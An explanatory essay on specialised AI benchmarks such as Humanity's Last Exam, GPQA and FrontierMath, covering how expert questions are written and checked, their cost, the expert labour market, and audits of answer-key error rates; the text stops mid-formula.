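# Specialised benchmarks for frontier AI models and the difficulty of getting expert-labelled data

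## What is a specialised benchmark, and why does it need experts?

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Most public claims about progress in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are based on benchmark scores. A specialised benchmark covers a field, such as virology, research mathematics, radiology or geopolitical forecasting, in which few people can write a good question or tell whether an answer is right. Its makers need experts at nearly every stage, and few are available.

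*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a 2021 set of school mathematics problems, the task is to answer word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score measures performance on the task, but people usually use it to make claims about the phenomenon. "Construct validity" is how well the score supports those claims. For example, a high score on medical licensing exam questions shows that a model can answer such questions, but it would take further evidence to show that the model could look after patients.

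### The parts of a benchmark

An item is one question or task, together with whatever is needed to score it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a broad academic exam of 2,500 questions, required each contributor to submit the question, the answer, a detailed rationale, the subject, and their name and institution. The answer key is the set of answers that the benchmark's makers treat as correct, sometimes mistakenly. A scoring rule turns each response into a number.

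The results form a grid. The one in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* has 19 AI systems as rows and 1,792 items as columns, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one, and many cells empty. The average of a row is that system's score, and the average of a column is the share of systems that solved the item. A column of zeros may mean that the item is very hard or that its answer key is wrong, and the grid alone can't show which.

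Four formats account for most items. The examples here are invented.

In a multiple-choice item, the model picks an answer from a list: "Which rock forms when heat and pressure transform limestone? (A) basalt, (B) marble, (C) slate, (D) pumice." The answer key is a single letter, B, so a short program can mark the response. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, which is the baseline for judging a model's score.

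A short exact-answer item has no list of answers to choose from. An example is "Someone tosses a fair coin four times. What is the probability of exactly two heads?" The answer key gives 3/8, but a model might reply "0.375", which is the same number written differently. Phan and colleagues therefore had a second language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, judge whether the response and the key were equivalent.

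Longer work needs a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. For example, there is no single right answer to the task "Write a one-page letter for a tenant whose landlord has kept the whole deposit over a scuffed wall." A rubric might give 3 points for separating ordinary wear from damage, 3 for requesting an itemised list of deductions and 2 for setting a deadline, and deduct 2 for citing a law that does not exist. A letter that does everything except set the deadline gets 6 out of 8. The 1,346 professional tasks in *Xpertbench* (2026) have an average of 17 criteria each. A person or a model grader (a language model that marks another model's answers) checks each answer against the list.

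The last format is the probability forecast, in which the model gives a probability for a question such as "Will the Thames Barrier close at least once in January 2027?" No answer key exists until someone rules on how the question turned out, a ruling called the resolution. A common scoring rule is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the barrier closes and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays open. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25 whatever happens.

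Benchmark makers rely heavily on exact matching, the cheapest kind of marking. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used it for at least part of the scoring, while 17.1% used model graders and 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching shifts the effort from marking answers to writing questions, because someone has to find problems that require expertise but have answers a program can compare, and much professional work doesn't produce such answers.

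The remaining part is the human baseline, the score that a stated group of people gets on the same items under stated conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the model, and proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a test of general cognition, but its members would mostly guess on a virology test. A specialised benchmark therefore needs a baseline from specialists, and readers need to know which specialists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications and fields, and how they were recruited.

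A human baseline can considerably change how readers interpret a result. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of other Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) adds human expert scores to the same chart. The model scores above the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed had a human baseline.

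### From general to specialised tests

Early language benchmarks soon became too easy for the best models. GLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks, appeared in 2018, and the best models passed the human score within a year. They soon did the same on SuperGLUE, its harder successor from 2019. In response, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much broader test, now known as MMLU, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

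MMLU needed little new expert labour. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-3, the largest model in the original paper, scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model with extra training on other question-answering datasets, had the highest score of any model, at 48.9%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. They used the 95th-percentile test-taker's score for exams that had published one (about 87% for the medical questions) and made what they called an educated guess for the rest.

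Models passed the expert figure in just over three years. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported 60% for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021, which forecasters on the Hypermind platform had expected between June 2022 and June 2023. Two years later, *Gemini* (2023) reported 90.04% for Google's Gemini Ultra, up from a previous best of 86.4% and the first result above the expert figure. The claim to have passed human experts therefore rested on a lead of a quarter of a percentage point over a figure that was partly guesswork.

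In 2025, Phan and colleagues cited scores above 90% on MMLU as the reason for writing a harder exam. MMLU had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored so high that the test no longer separated them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated.

Newer benchmarks use questions that fewer people can answer. GPQA (2023) contains graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath (2024) contains advanced and research-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (2025) covers more than a hundred subjects. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trend within mathematics, from the school arithmetic of GSM8K through competition and olympiad problems to FrontierMath, where a single problem can take an expert days. According to the paper, each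 generation of tests needed more specialised authors and more checking than the last, and models saturated it sooner.

New questions also reduce the risk of contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's items or answers appear in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer without working it out. Questions gathered from the open web, as MMLU's were, are especially at risk. Benchmark makers usually guard against this by keeping a held-out set of private items so that nobody can train a model on them.

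### When the model disagrees with the key

When a benchmark is new and a model's answer differs from the answer key, the model is nearly always wrong. This stops being true as models improve, because errors in the key account for a growing share of the mismatches.

As models improve, errors in a benchmark's answer key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. If the key to a 1,000-item test is wrong on 50 items, a model that is right half the time will miss 475 of the 950 sound items and lose another 25 marks for giving the true answer where the key is wrong. Key errors then account for 25 of its 500 lost marks, or 5%. A model that is right 95% of the time will miss about 48 sound items and lose about 48 marks to key errors, so they account for half of its apparent mistakes. (This assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the key's, and leaves aside the few items on which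 both are wrong.) That model is as reliable as the people who wrote the key, so having the same people recheck the disputed items will not settle much.

A 5% error rate is a realistic assumption. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. If a perfect model lost a mark on every faulty question, it would score about 93.5%, so many of the differences between scores above 90% are small enough to come from errors in the answer key. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had some fault. Ten leading models looked mediocre on the full virology sample, scoring between 55% and 60%, but scored between 86% and 93% once Gema and colleagues removed the faulty questions.

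Most of those errors were easy to correct. Many of the virology questions with wrong answer keys were fairly simple, and Gema and colleagues suspect the errors arose when the questions were copied from a textbook. In a research-level test, the disputed question may belong to a subfield with a handful of active specialists, and only they can tell whether the model or the key is correct.

Seniority is a poor guide to who has the expertise a benchmark needs. *DeepFact* (2026), a project on checking the long research reports that AI agents write, recruited current PhD students and had each of them verify reports on their own research questions. In pilot audits, more senior researchers, including faculty, had often been less attuned to fine details. The project needed people with recent, close knowledge of one narrow topic, and that knowledge was scarce.

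Marro and colleagues expect the problem to become general. They describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer reliably write questions that challenge the best models, verify the reference answers, judge whole solutions, or tell a hard problem from a badly posed one. They think proof assistants such as Lean, which check mathematical arguments by machine, will only partly help. Translating an ordinary proof into formal language often takes more effort than writing the proof did, and the formal statement that a machine verifies may not match the intended question. The projection is plausible, but their own experiment does not show that mathematics has reached that point. A mathematician in the area could check the sample questions they print, such as finding the genus of a plane curve. They also note that checking one alleged error in a long proof is far easier than certifying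 the whole proof, so experts can remain useful even after they can no longer certify whole proofs.

### Three separate costs

Discussions of "expert data" tend to run together three kinds of work that need different people and fail in different ways.

Experts are needed first to write the items. According to Marro and colleagues, research mathematicians reportedly spent months on the few hundred problems in FrontierMath. Recruiting experts takes further work before the writing starts. Candidates for *Xpertbench* needed at least three years of practical experience, then had to pass an exam in their field and a trial task that a senior colleague reviewed.

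Each item also has to be verified, preferably by someone other than its author. The *DeepFact* checks took more than 400 hours of expert time at an average of about $30 an hour, or upwards of $12,000 in pay alone. Verification can also distort the test. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), which concerns updating software projects when the code they depend on changes, has a human-verified subset that contains only problems its annotators managed to solve. This excludes harder problems that somebody else could have solved, so scores on the subset may overstate the models' ability.

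Measuring human performance requires another group of experts, because someone who wrote or reviewed an item cannot be fairly tested on it. The group must also be large enough to give a precise estimate. If experts supply 100 independent answers and get half of them right, sampling error alone leaves a margin of about ten percentage points either way. Makers who run short of money can skip this stage and still publish a benchmark, which may be partly why so few benchmarks have a human baseline.

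What it takes to build a benchmark depends on where the correct answers come from, which varies by field. The table gives one benchmark for each kind of data, including three not yet mentioned: HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations; MMAU, on speech, music and other sounds; and GIFT-Eval, on forecasting numerical series such as energy use and sales. In forecasting and time series, events or later measurements eventually supply the answer, so the makers mainly have to wait and keep records. In the other fields, the answer key depends on somebody's judgement.

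| Field | Benchmark | Where the correct answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath | Mathematicians who write each problem with its answer |
| Biology and chemistry | Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists who write and review the questions |
| Medicine | HealthBench | Physicians who write the rubrics |
| Professional work | *Xpertbench* | Rubrics, with practitioners of at least three years' experience as the experts |
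| Forecasting | ForecastBench | Real events after the date of the forecast |
| Images | Humanity's Last Exam (about 14% of its questions include an image) | The question's author, subject to expert review |
| Sound | MMAU | Human annotators who write questions and answers about audio clips |
| Time series | GIFT-Eval | Later values of the same recorded series |

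## How are expert questions written and checked, and what do they cost?

GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and the original FrontierMath all collected original questions from experts. Their methods for deciding which questions to trust differed, and this largely determined where the money and unpaid time went.

### GPQA: other people answer the question

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Another expert in the field tried to answer each draft question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a second expert tried the revised question. Skilled people from other fields then tried to answer the same question with access to the web.

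According to Steel.dev's leaderboard page, *General reasoning benchmark*, experts with PhDs in the relevant field got 65% of the questions right, or 74% after discounting identified mistakes. Non-experts got 34%, even with half an hour or more of unrestricted web access.

Each question has four options. If the non-experts guessed whenever they did not know, they scored 34% by working out only about 12% of the answers (12% plus a quarter of the remaining 88%). This supports the makers' claim that the questions are "Google-proof".

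The experts' result is harder to interpret. An expert who misses a question may have made a careless mistake, may specialise in a different part of the field, or may be right when the answer key is wrong. Discounting the identified mistakes removes some of the careless ones, but about a quarter of the answers still disagree with the key.

Checking all 448 questions this way takes 224 hours if one non-expert spends half an hour on each. The question writers and experts must also be paid.

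### HLE: the question must first defeat the models

Phan and colleagues first screened questions for HLE by adversarial filtering, which means keeping only questions that current models get wrong. They automatically tested each contributor's question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all leading models at the time, and also tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

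Contributors made over 70,000 logged attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that were too hard for the models. The public test contains 2,500 of these. Roughly one in five passed each stage, although several attempts could involve the same question, because contributors could revise it and try again. Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to revise a question, for example by adding more answer choices, when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

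Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed each remaining question one to three times, scoring it from 0 to 5 and sending comments to the author. Their instructions ruled out questions that asked for proofs or explanations, questions about ethics, and questions that a web search would answer. The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, so a question could pass the first round without anyone except its author having worked out the answer.

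For the second round, the organisers chose the most thorough of these reviewers and trained them to select the best questions using the earlier comments and a new scale from 0 to 6. One of the low grades was for artificial difficulty, such as a large calculation that is hard only because the model has no calculator. The organisers then gave final approval.

Slower checks covered samples of the test. Before release, expert reviewers audited two samples of 300 questions, and the question writers could reply. The organisers estimated that experts still disagreed with about 15% of the public set. Students from leading US universities also solved a sample in full, and the organisers invited outsiders to report errors through a "bug bounty".

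The prize pool was $500,000. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, so about 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions earned no prize money. The people who wrote them could still become co-authors of the paper, which evidently mattered to academics, since nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed.

### FrontierMath: the answer must be hard to guess

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson's *FrontierMath* (2024) describes a smaller, slower project in which their organisation, Epoch AI, worked with more than 60 mathematicians on several hundred unpublished problems. Each problem typically takes a specialist hours or days to solve.

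Each answer had to be an exact whole number or a mathematical object, such as a matrix or a formula, so that a script could compare the model's answer with the known solution. The answer also had to be "guessproof", meaning that someone would have less than a 1% chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics.

For example, a question writer might replace "Does this equation have a solution in whole numbers?", which gives a guesser an even chance, with "What is the sum of all its solutions below one million?", which is almost impossible to guess and can still be marked by a script. But the script checks only the final number. A model with access to Python, as the models in this test had, may find that number by experiment without proving it is correct, and the proof is usually the main goal in research mathematics.

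Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity, looked for shortcuts to the answer, and checked its difficulty rating. A second review of a random subsample still found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. None of the six models tested at launch solved more than 2% of the problems.

### What each design rewards

HLE sent a question to human reviewers only if the models had answered it incorrectly. A question can pass this test because it is very hard, or because its answer key is wrong and a model that gives the true answer is marked incorrect.

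Suppose, for illustration, that the 70,000 attempts were all separate questions and that 3% of them, or 2,100, had a wrong key. Nearly all of those would pass the model filter and make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The filter would have raised the error rate fivefold, even if everyone had acted in good faith. The organisers knew that stumping a model was not enough, so they added human review and awarded the prizes on their own judgement of quality. But a reviewer who spends three to five minutes on a question is much more likely to catch bad wording than a wrong answer to a hard question.

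GPQA checked its questions mostly by having other people answer them. This is expensive, but an expert who works out an answer without seeing the answer key can't be influenced by it, and ambiguous wording tends to show up as a wrong answer. The method works only for questions that somebody else can answer in a reasonable time.

FrontierMath relied on mathematicians to write correct problems and on their peers to check them. Reviewers rated each problem's difficulty, so models' failure to match a wrong answer key did not make a problem count as more difficult. Checking was the hard part because independently confirming an answer might take a reviewer as long as it would take any other specialist to solve the problem.

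HLE's bug bounty and a similar programme at Epoch also offered rewards for finding errors. These are the most direct payments for checking in any of the three designs, but they uncover only the errors that someone outside the project has the knowledge and patience to find.

### The market for expert labour

Benchmark makers compete for experts with the companies that build the models, which want the same people to produce training data. Much of this work goes through intermediaries. The best documented is Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put Mercor's half-year gross revenue at $614 million, about 91% of it from makers of large AI models. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

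Surge AI supplies training data to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business article from Dagens PS that draws partly on the magazine Fast Company, reports that Surge has passed $1 billion in revenue and has hundreds of thousands of gig workers. Scale AI, an older data company, ran HLE with the Center for AI Safety, so the industry that supplies training data also helps make the tests.

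Much of the work of producing training data closely resembles benchmark construction. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026, in Chinese) follows a Mercor contractor, Katya (a pseudonym), onto a project where several hundred people wrote sample requests to a chatbot, an ideal answer to each request, and a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. A task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. A rubric-graded benchmark item has the same parts, but this customer intended to use them to train a model.

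Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story, gives up to $250 for a dermatologist and up to $150 for a poet. Mercor advertised up to $60 an hour for a mathematician to write original questions with solutions and rate their difficulty, which is roughly what FrontierMath's question writers do. These rates seem to depend more on what people could earn elsewhere than on how hard the questions are.

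The highest advertised rates are also a poor guide to what most people earn. Dagens PS reported that Mercor's advertisements offered lawyers $60 to $150 an hour, and Mercor's stated average across all fields was $111. Mercor's compilation of figures from job sites put the average for all AI trainers at $31. *DeepFact*, an academic project, paid about $30 an hour, roughly a quarter of Mercor's stated average for its experts.

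For many contractors, this work can't be a full-time job. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or little more than an hour's work at the average rate. The work can also stop without warning. One contractor, Katya, had her project paused two days after she started and later cancelled.

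Screening is mostly automated. Applicants to Mercor have a video interview with an AI interviewer, and a small percentage have to share their screens to show their work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports the company's claim that it accepts 1–2% of applicants. A low acceptance rate shows that many people apply, but it is weak evidence that those accepted can judge a specialist question. The entry exam and trial task for *Xpertbench* tested that ability more directly.

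There is some evidence that contractors use language models to do their work. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Mint, that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI output. She gave no figure, so her statement doesn't show how common the practice is. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent it. The software may catch someone pasting text from a chatbot on a work computer, but it is unlikely to catch someone reading from a phone. Mercor also has a commercial reason to present the problem as under control.

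If a contractor asks a chatbot whether a benchmark answer is right, the resulting "expert label" partly reflects the chatbot's output. Models that make the same mistakes as the chatbot will then score higher than they should, and a second contractor who consults the same chatbot will appear to confirm the label.

### A cost per question

HLE's $500,000 prize pool comes to $200 for each of its 2,500 public questions. That figure leaves out reviewers' time and nearly all the work of writing questions, so it doesn't show what the test would cost if everyone were paid by the hour.

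The Information reported that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions, which took about two hours each. One question required biologists to compare laboratory methods for measuring how variants in regulatory DNA affect gene expression, and to recommend one for a budget under $50,000. These figures are a starting point for estimating what benchmark questions cost, but the answers were meant for improving models, and writing a new question may take more or less time than answering one.

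The estimate below assumes a rate of $100 an hour for everyone. The counts of attempts and questions and the ranges for first-round reviews come from Phan and colleagues.

| Work | Assumption | Hours | Cost per public question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the 13,000 questions that defeated the models | Two hours each | 26,000 | $1,040 |
| The other 57,000 attempts | 15 minutes each | 14,250 | $570 |
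| First-round review of 13,000 questions | Two reviews each, at four minutes per review | 1,733 | $69 |
| Second-round review | 5,000 questions considered, at ten minutes each | 833 | $33 |
| Independent solutions (not part of HLE's standard review) | Two experts per public question, at two hours each | 10,000 | $400 |
| Total | | about 52,800 | about $2,100 |

On these assumptions, a question costs about ten times the prize money. Without the independent solutions, it costs about $1,700. Both figures count hourly pay instead of the prizes. Contributors donated most of the difference between the full cost and the prize money.

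The writing times are the least certain figures, because HLE does not report them. If each surviving question took one hour to write instead of two, the total would fall to about $1,600. The hourly rate matters just as much. The total would be about $1,270 at the $60 an hour that Mercor advertised for mathematicians, and about $3,600 at the $170 an hour it advertised for physicists.

Buying through an intermediary would add the intermediary's margin. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June, while it was paying contractors over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If those company figures are comparable, customers pay about $1.37 for each dollar contractors receive, which would raise the estimate to about $2,900.

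About two-thirds of the hours in the table go into questions that never reach the public test. This share should grow as models improve, because fewer of the questions experts write will defeat them. Bogdan Grechuk, a University of Leicester mathematician who co-authored the FrontierMath paper and trains models for Surge AI, already has this difficulty. He writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, and the latest ChatGPT solves them within half an hour.

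First-round review is the second-cheapest item in the table, at $69. Independent solutions would catch far more errors but cost nearly six times as much. The gap is much wider for harder problems. If two specialists each need an eight-hour day to solve a FrontierMath problem, checking it costs $1,600 at the same rate. Checking 300 such problems would cost $480,000, almost as much as HLE's entire prize pool, and that excludes the cost of writing the questions.

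### Why more money does not solve the problem in small fields

A higher hourly rate attracts more question writers in fields with many qualified people, such as law and software engineering, where $400 an hour will persuade some of them to spend an evening writing questions. In a narrow research speciality, higher pay mainly buys more hours from the same few people, because training another specialist takes years.

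Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that AI companies want three to four times as much expert labour as Mercor can supply. He has a commercial interest in describing that labour as scarce, and the figure covers all fields combined. But if it is roughly right, benchmark makers in the smallest fields are competing for experts who are already offered more work than they have time to do.

Reviewers need to know a question's specific area, and general ability does not replace that knowledge. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, looked at some of the FrontierMath problems and said that they were not really in his area and "looked like things I had no idea how to solve". If Gowers cannot readily check a problem outside his area, a reviewer whose only qualification is a doctorate in mathematics probably can't either.

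The shortage also makes independent checking difficult. Suppose a speciality has ten active researchers. Three write questions and two others review them, which leaves five who have not seen the questions and could provide a human baseline. Some of those five will have trained under one of the question writers, or will be under contract to a company whose model will be tested. Doubling the pay does not increase the number of researchers. People who learned the subject from the same teachers and papers may also share a mistaken belief about an answer.

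In several cases, one HLE reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, and the answer could not be confirmed without it. A benchmark maker who can find only one reviewer cannot tell whether that person has missed something similar. HLE also includes questions based on contributors' own experiments, which outside reviewers often cannot verify from the published literature. Checking some of these properly would mean repeating the experiment.

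The pool of possible reviewers may be larger than it looks. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, thought that a graduate student in a related field, using a modern AI model and algebra software, might be able to solve the FrontierMath problems he saw. Such students are much easier to find than specialists, and they could do much of the checking, especially where a calculation can confirm the answer. But they would be relying on the kind of system that the benchmark is meant to test. When the model and the answer key disagree, someone still has to decide between them without relying on the model, and in a small field that person may well be the one who wrote the question.

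## How often are the experts' answers wrong?

Auditors' estimates of the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with a wrong or disputed answer range from about 15% to 29%, depending on which questions they checked and what they counted as an error. FrontierMath's makers reviewed their own answer key and found errors in 42% of the problems.

### Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse builds AI agents that search scientific literature. While testing them on HLE's biology and chemistry questions, its staff noticed answers that looked wrong. They used an agent and a team of human experts to check the answers and rationales for the 321 text-only questions in those subjects against published research. Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. FutureHouse gave this margin as a 95% confidence interval, but it looks too narrow, since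 sampling error alone on 321 questions would be about five points.

The answer key for one HLE question gave oganesson, an artificial element, as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases omit it. FutureHouse blamed such questions on HLE's incentives, since writers had to produce questions that a model would get wrong and reviewers did not have to verify the answers in full.

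A contributor's answer that contradicts published work may still be right, because their own experiments may have shown something that isn't in the literature. But a model that answers from the published science will be marked wrong.

Phan and colleagues call their own estimates disagreement rates, because a reviewer who disputes an answer may be mistaken. They audited a first sample of 300 questions, looked for features that the imprecise ones shared, such as answers that depended on rounding or question writers with low acceptance rates, and removed or revised similar questions. They then audited a fresh sample of 300 and estimated a rate of 15.4% for the public set. With a sample of that size, the number of disputed answers among all 2,500 questions could be between about 280 and 490.

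In response to FutureHouse, they also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if they had counted every question on which even one expert dissented, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's.

The counting rule alone therefore accounts for seven points. Suppose three reviewers check a sound question and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If one rejection is enough, the audit will flag about 14% of sound questions. Phan and colleagues avoided many of these false alarms by using several reviewers and letting the author reply. However, authors have a stake in keeping their questions in the test, and some may have persuaded reviewers to accept wrong answers. For biology and chemistry, the true error rate is probably between 18% and 29%.

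The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. The team worked at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and so has an interest in HLE scores. Outside specialists first judged each question, answer and rationale separately. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the answer key. Alibaba's own experts then passed a question only if they saw no problem with its wording or answer. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged.

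In the second stage, two outside teams independently proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable, and the internal experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are "uncertain", meaning the team could not establish whether they were valid.

The 73% figure for HLE includes questions whose answers were not shown to be wrong. Some revisions changed only the rationale, which does not affect scoring. The repair stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a doubtful question about classics or law went into the uncertain group more or less automatically.

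The models' scores give a rough idea of how many revisions affected the marking. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, but only 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions must make up about 26% of the set (9.95 divided by 38.0). The same calculation gives almost exactly the same figure for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the last two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the wording or answer that the team thought worth fixing, and some of the uncertain ones are presumably also wrong.

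Some of those faults were only bad notation, which accounted for nearly 95% of the wording defects in computer science questions. The answers had more serious problems, as in all five fields most of the defective ones were incorrect. The share ranged from around 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

### FrontierMath: from 1 in 20 to 42%

Mathematicians were supposed to verify each FrontierMath problem, but the benchmark's makers still found a higher share of errors than any of the HLE audits suggest. When Besiroglu and colleagues announced FrontierMath in November 2024, they said the 1-in-20 error rate from their second reviews was comparable to that of other major benchmarks, such as the image collection ImageNet, and promised more review.

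Epoch AI corrected two errors in Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, in January 2026, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One error was in the marking program, and regrading gave GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 credit for the problem. The other was in a problem statement. Epoch reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10%, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points.

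On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but wanted a thorough human review before it published new scores.

Version 2 came out a month later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected and 5 deleted problems among the 300 in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 and deleted 7. In total, Epoch corrected or deleted 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. It deleted 14% of Tier 4 but less than 2% of the easier tiers, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

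Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). All the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, ranked first with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The early estimate of 5% and the later one of 42% cover slightly different collections, since Epoch added problems after the announcement, including all of Tier 4. But if the error rate was about the same throughout, the second reviewers in 2024 caught only about one error in eight. That is plausible, because a reviewer who follows the author's solution line by line, instead of solving the problem from scratch, can easily repeat the author's mistake. The models of 2024 solved almost none of the problems, so their answers could not be used to check the key, as they could be by 2026.

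The format also meant that a small slip could make the whole answer wrong. If a solution has 20 steps and the author has a 2.7% chance of an error at each one, the final number will be wrong 42% of the time. A mathematician reading the solution as a proof might correct a dropped factor of two and carry on, but a script that compares responses with the wrong final answer will mark every correct response as a failure.

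### Why filtering adds to the problem

FrontierMath did not discard problems that models solved, so its errors have causes other than such filtering. In HLE, adversarial filtering made wrong answer keys more common among the remaining questions, by an amount that depends on three quantities.

Let *e* be the share of draft questions with a wrong key. Let *w* be the share of those questions that models fail, meaning that their answers don't match the key, and let *r* be the share of sound questions that models fail. As a fraction of all drafts, the wrong-key questions that survive the filter are e·w, and the sound questions that survive are (1 − e)·r. The share of survivors with a wrong key is therefore:

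P(wrong key | models fail) = e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·r)

Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, 5% of which have wrong answer keys, and the benchmark keeps only the questions that models fail. Suppose also that models fail 95% of the 500 questions with wrong keys, matching the key on the rest by luck or by making the same mistake as the author, and fail 15% of the 9,500 sound questions. The benchmark then keeps 475 questions with wrong keys and 1,425 sound ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 25%.

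The result depends heavily on how often the models fail on sound questions. The table varies only that rate and keeps the other two assumptions.

| Sound questions that models fail | Survivors from 10,000 drafts | Survivors with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8,075 | 6% |
| 15% | 1,900 | 25% |
| 5% | 950 | 50% |
| 1% | 570 | 83% |

Removing the questions that models answer correctly does little harm if the models are weak, but if they are very strong, most of the remaining questions have wrong expert answers. Using several models has a similar effect to using a stronger one, because a sound question is then kept only if every model gets it wrong, as was the case for exact-answer questions in HLE.

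These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for HLE. Human review also removes some questions with wrong answers. If reviewers caught half of these and rejected no sound questions, the share of wrong answers in the main example would fall from 25% to 14%. That is close to HLE's own estimate, but many other combinations of assumptions would give the same result.

A later clean-up step may have slightly raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. After release, Phan and colleagues looked for questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. This kept the test difficult, but such questions usually have correct keys, so the step removed mostly sound questions.

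The same pattern appears in programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real faults in software projects and uses automated tests to decide whether a model's repair works, so the tests serve as the answer key. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or roughly 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is so high partly because OpenAI examined only these problems, and faulty tests are more common among them for the reason just given. The 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

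Bugs in test code can also raise a model's score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which reports on an analysis by Epoch, describes bugs that make a task impossible and bugs that let a model pass without doing the task. An audit that covers only failed tasks will miss the bugs that let a model pass.

### What wrong keys do to scores and rankings

A model's score on a test with some wrong keys is:

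score = (1 − e)·a + e·g

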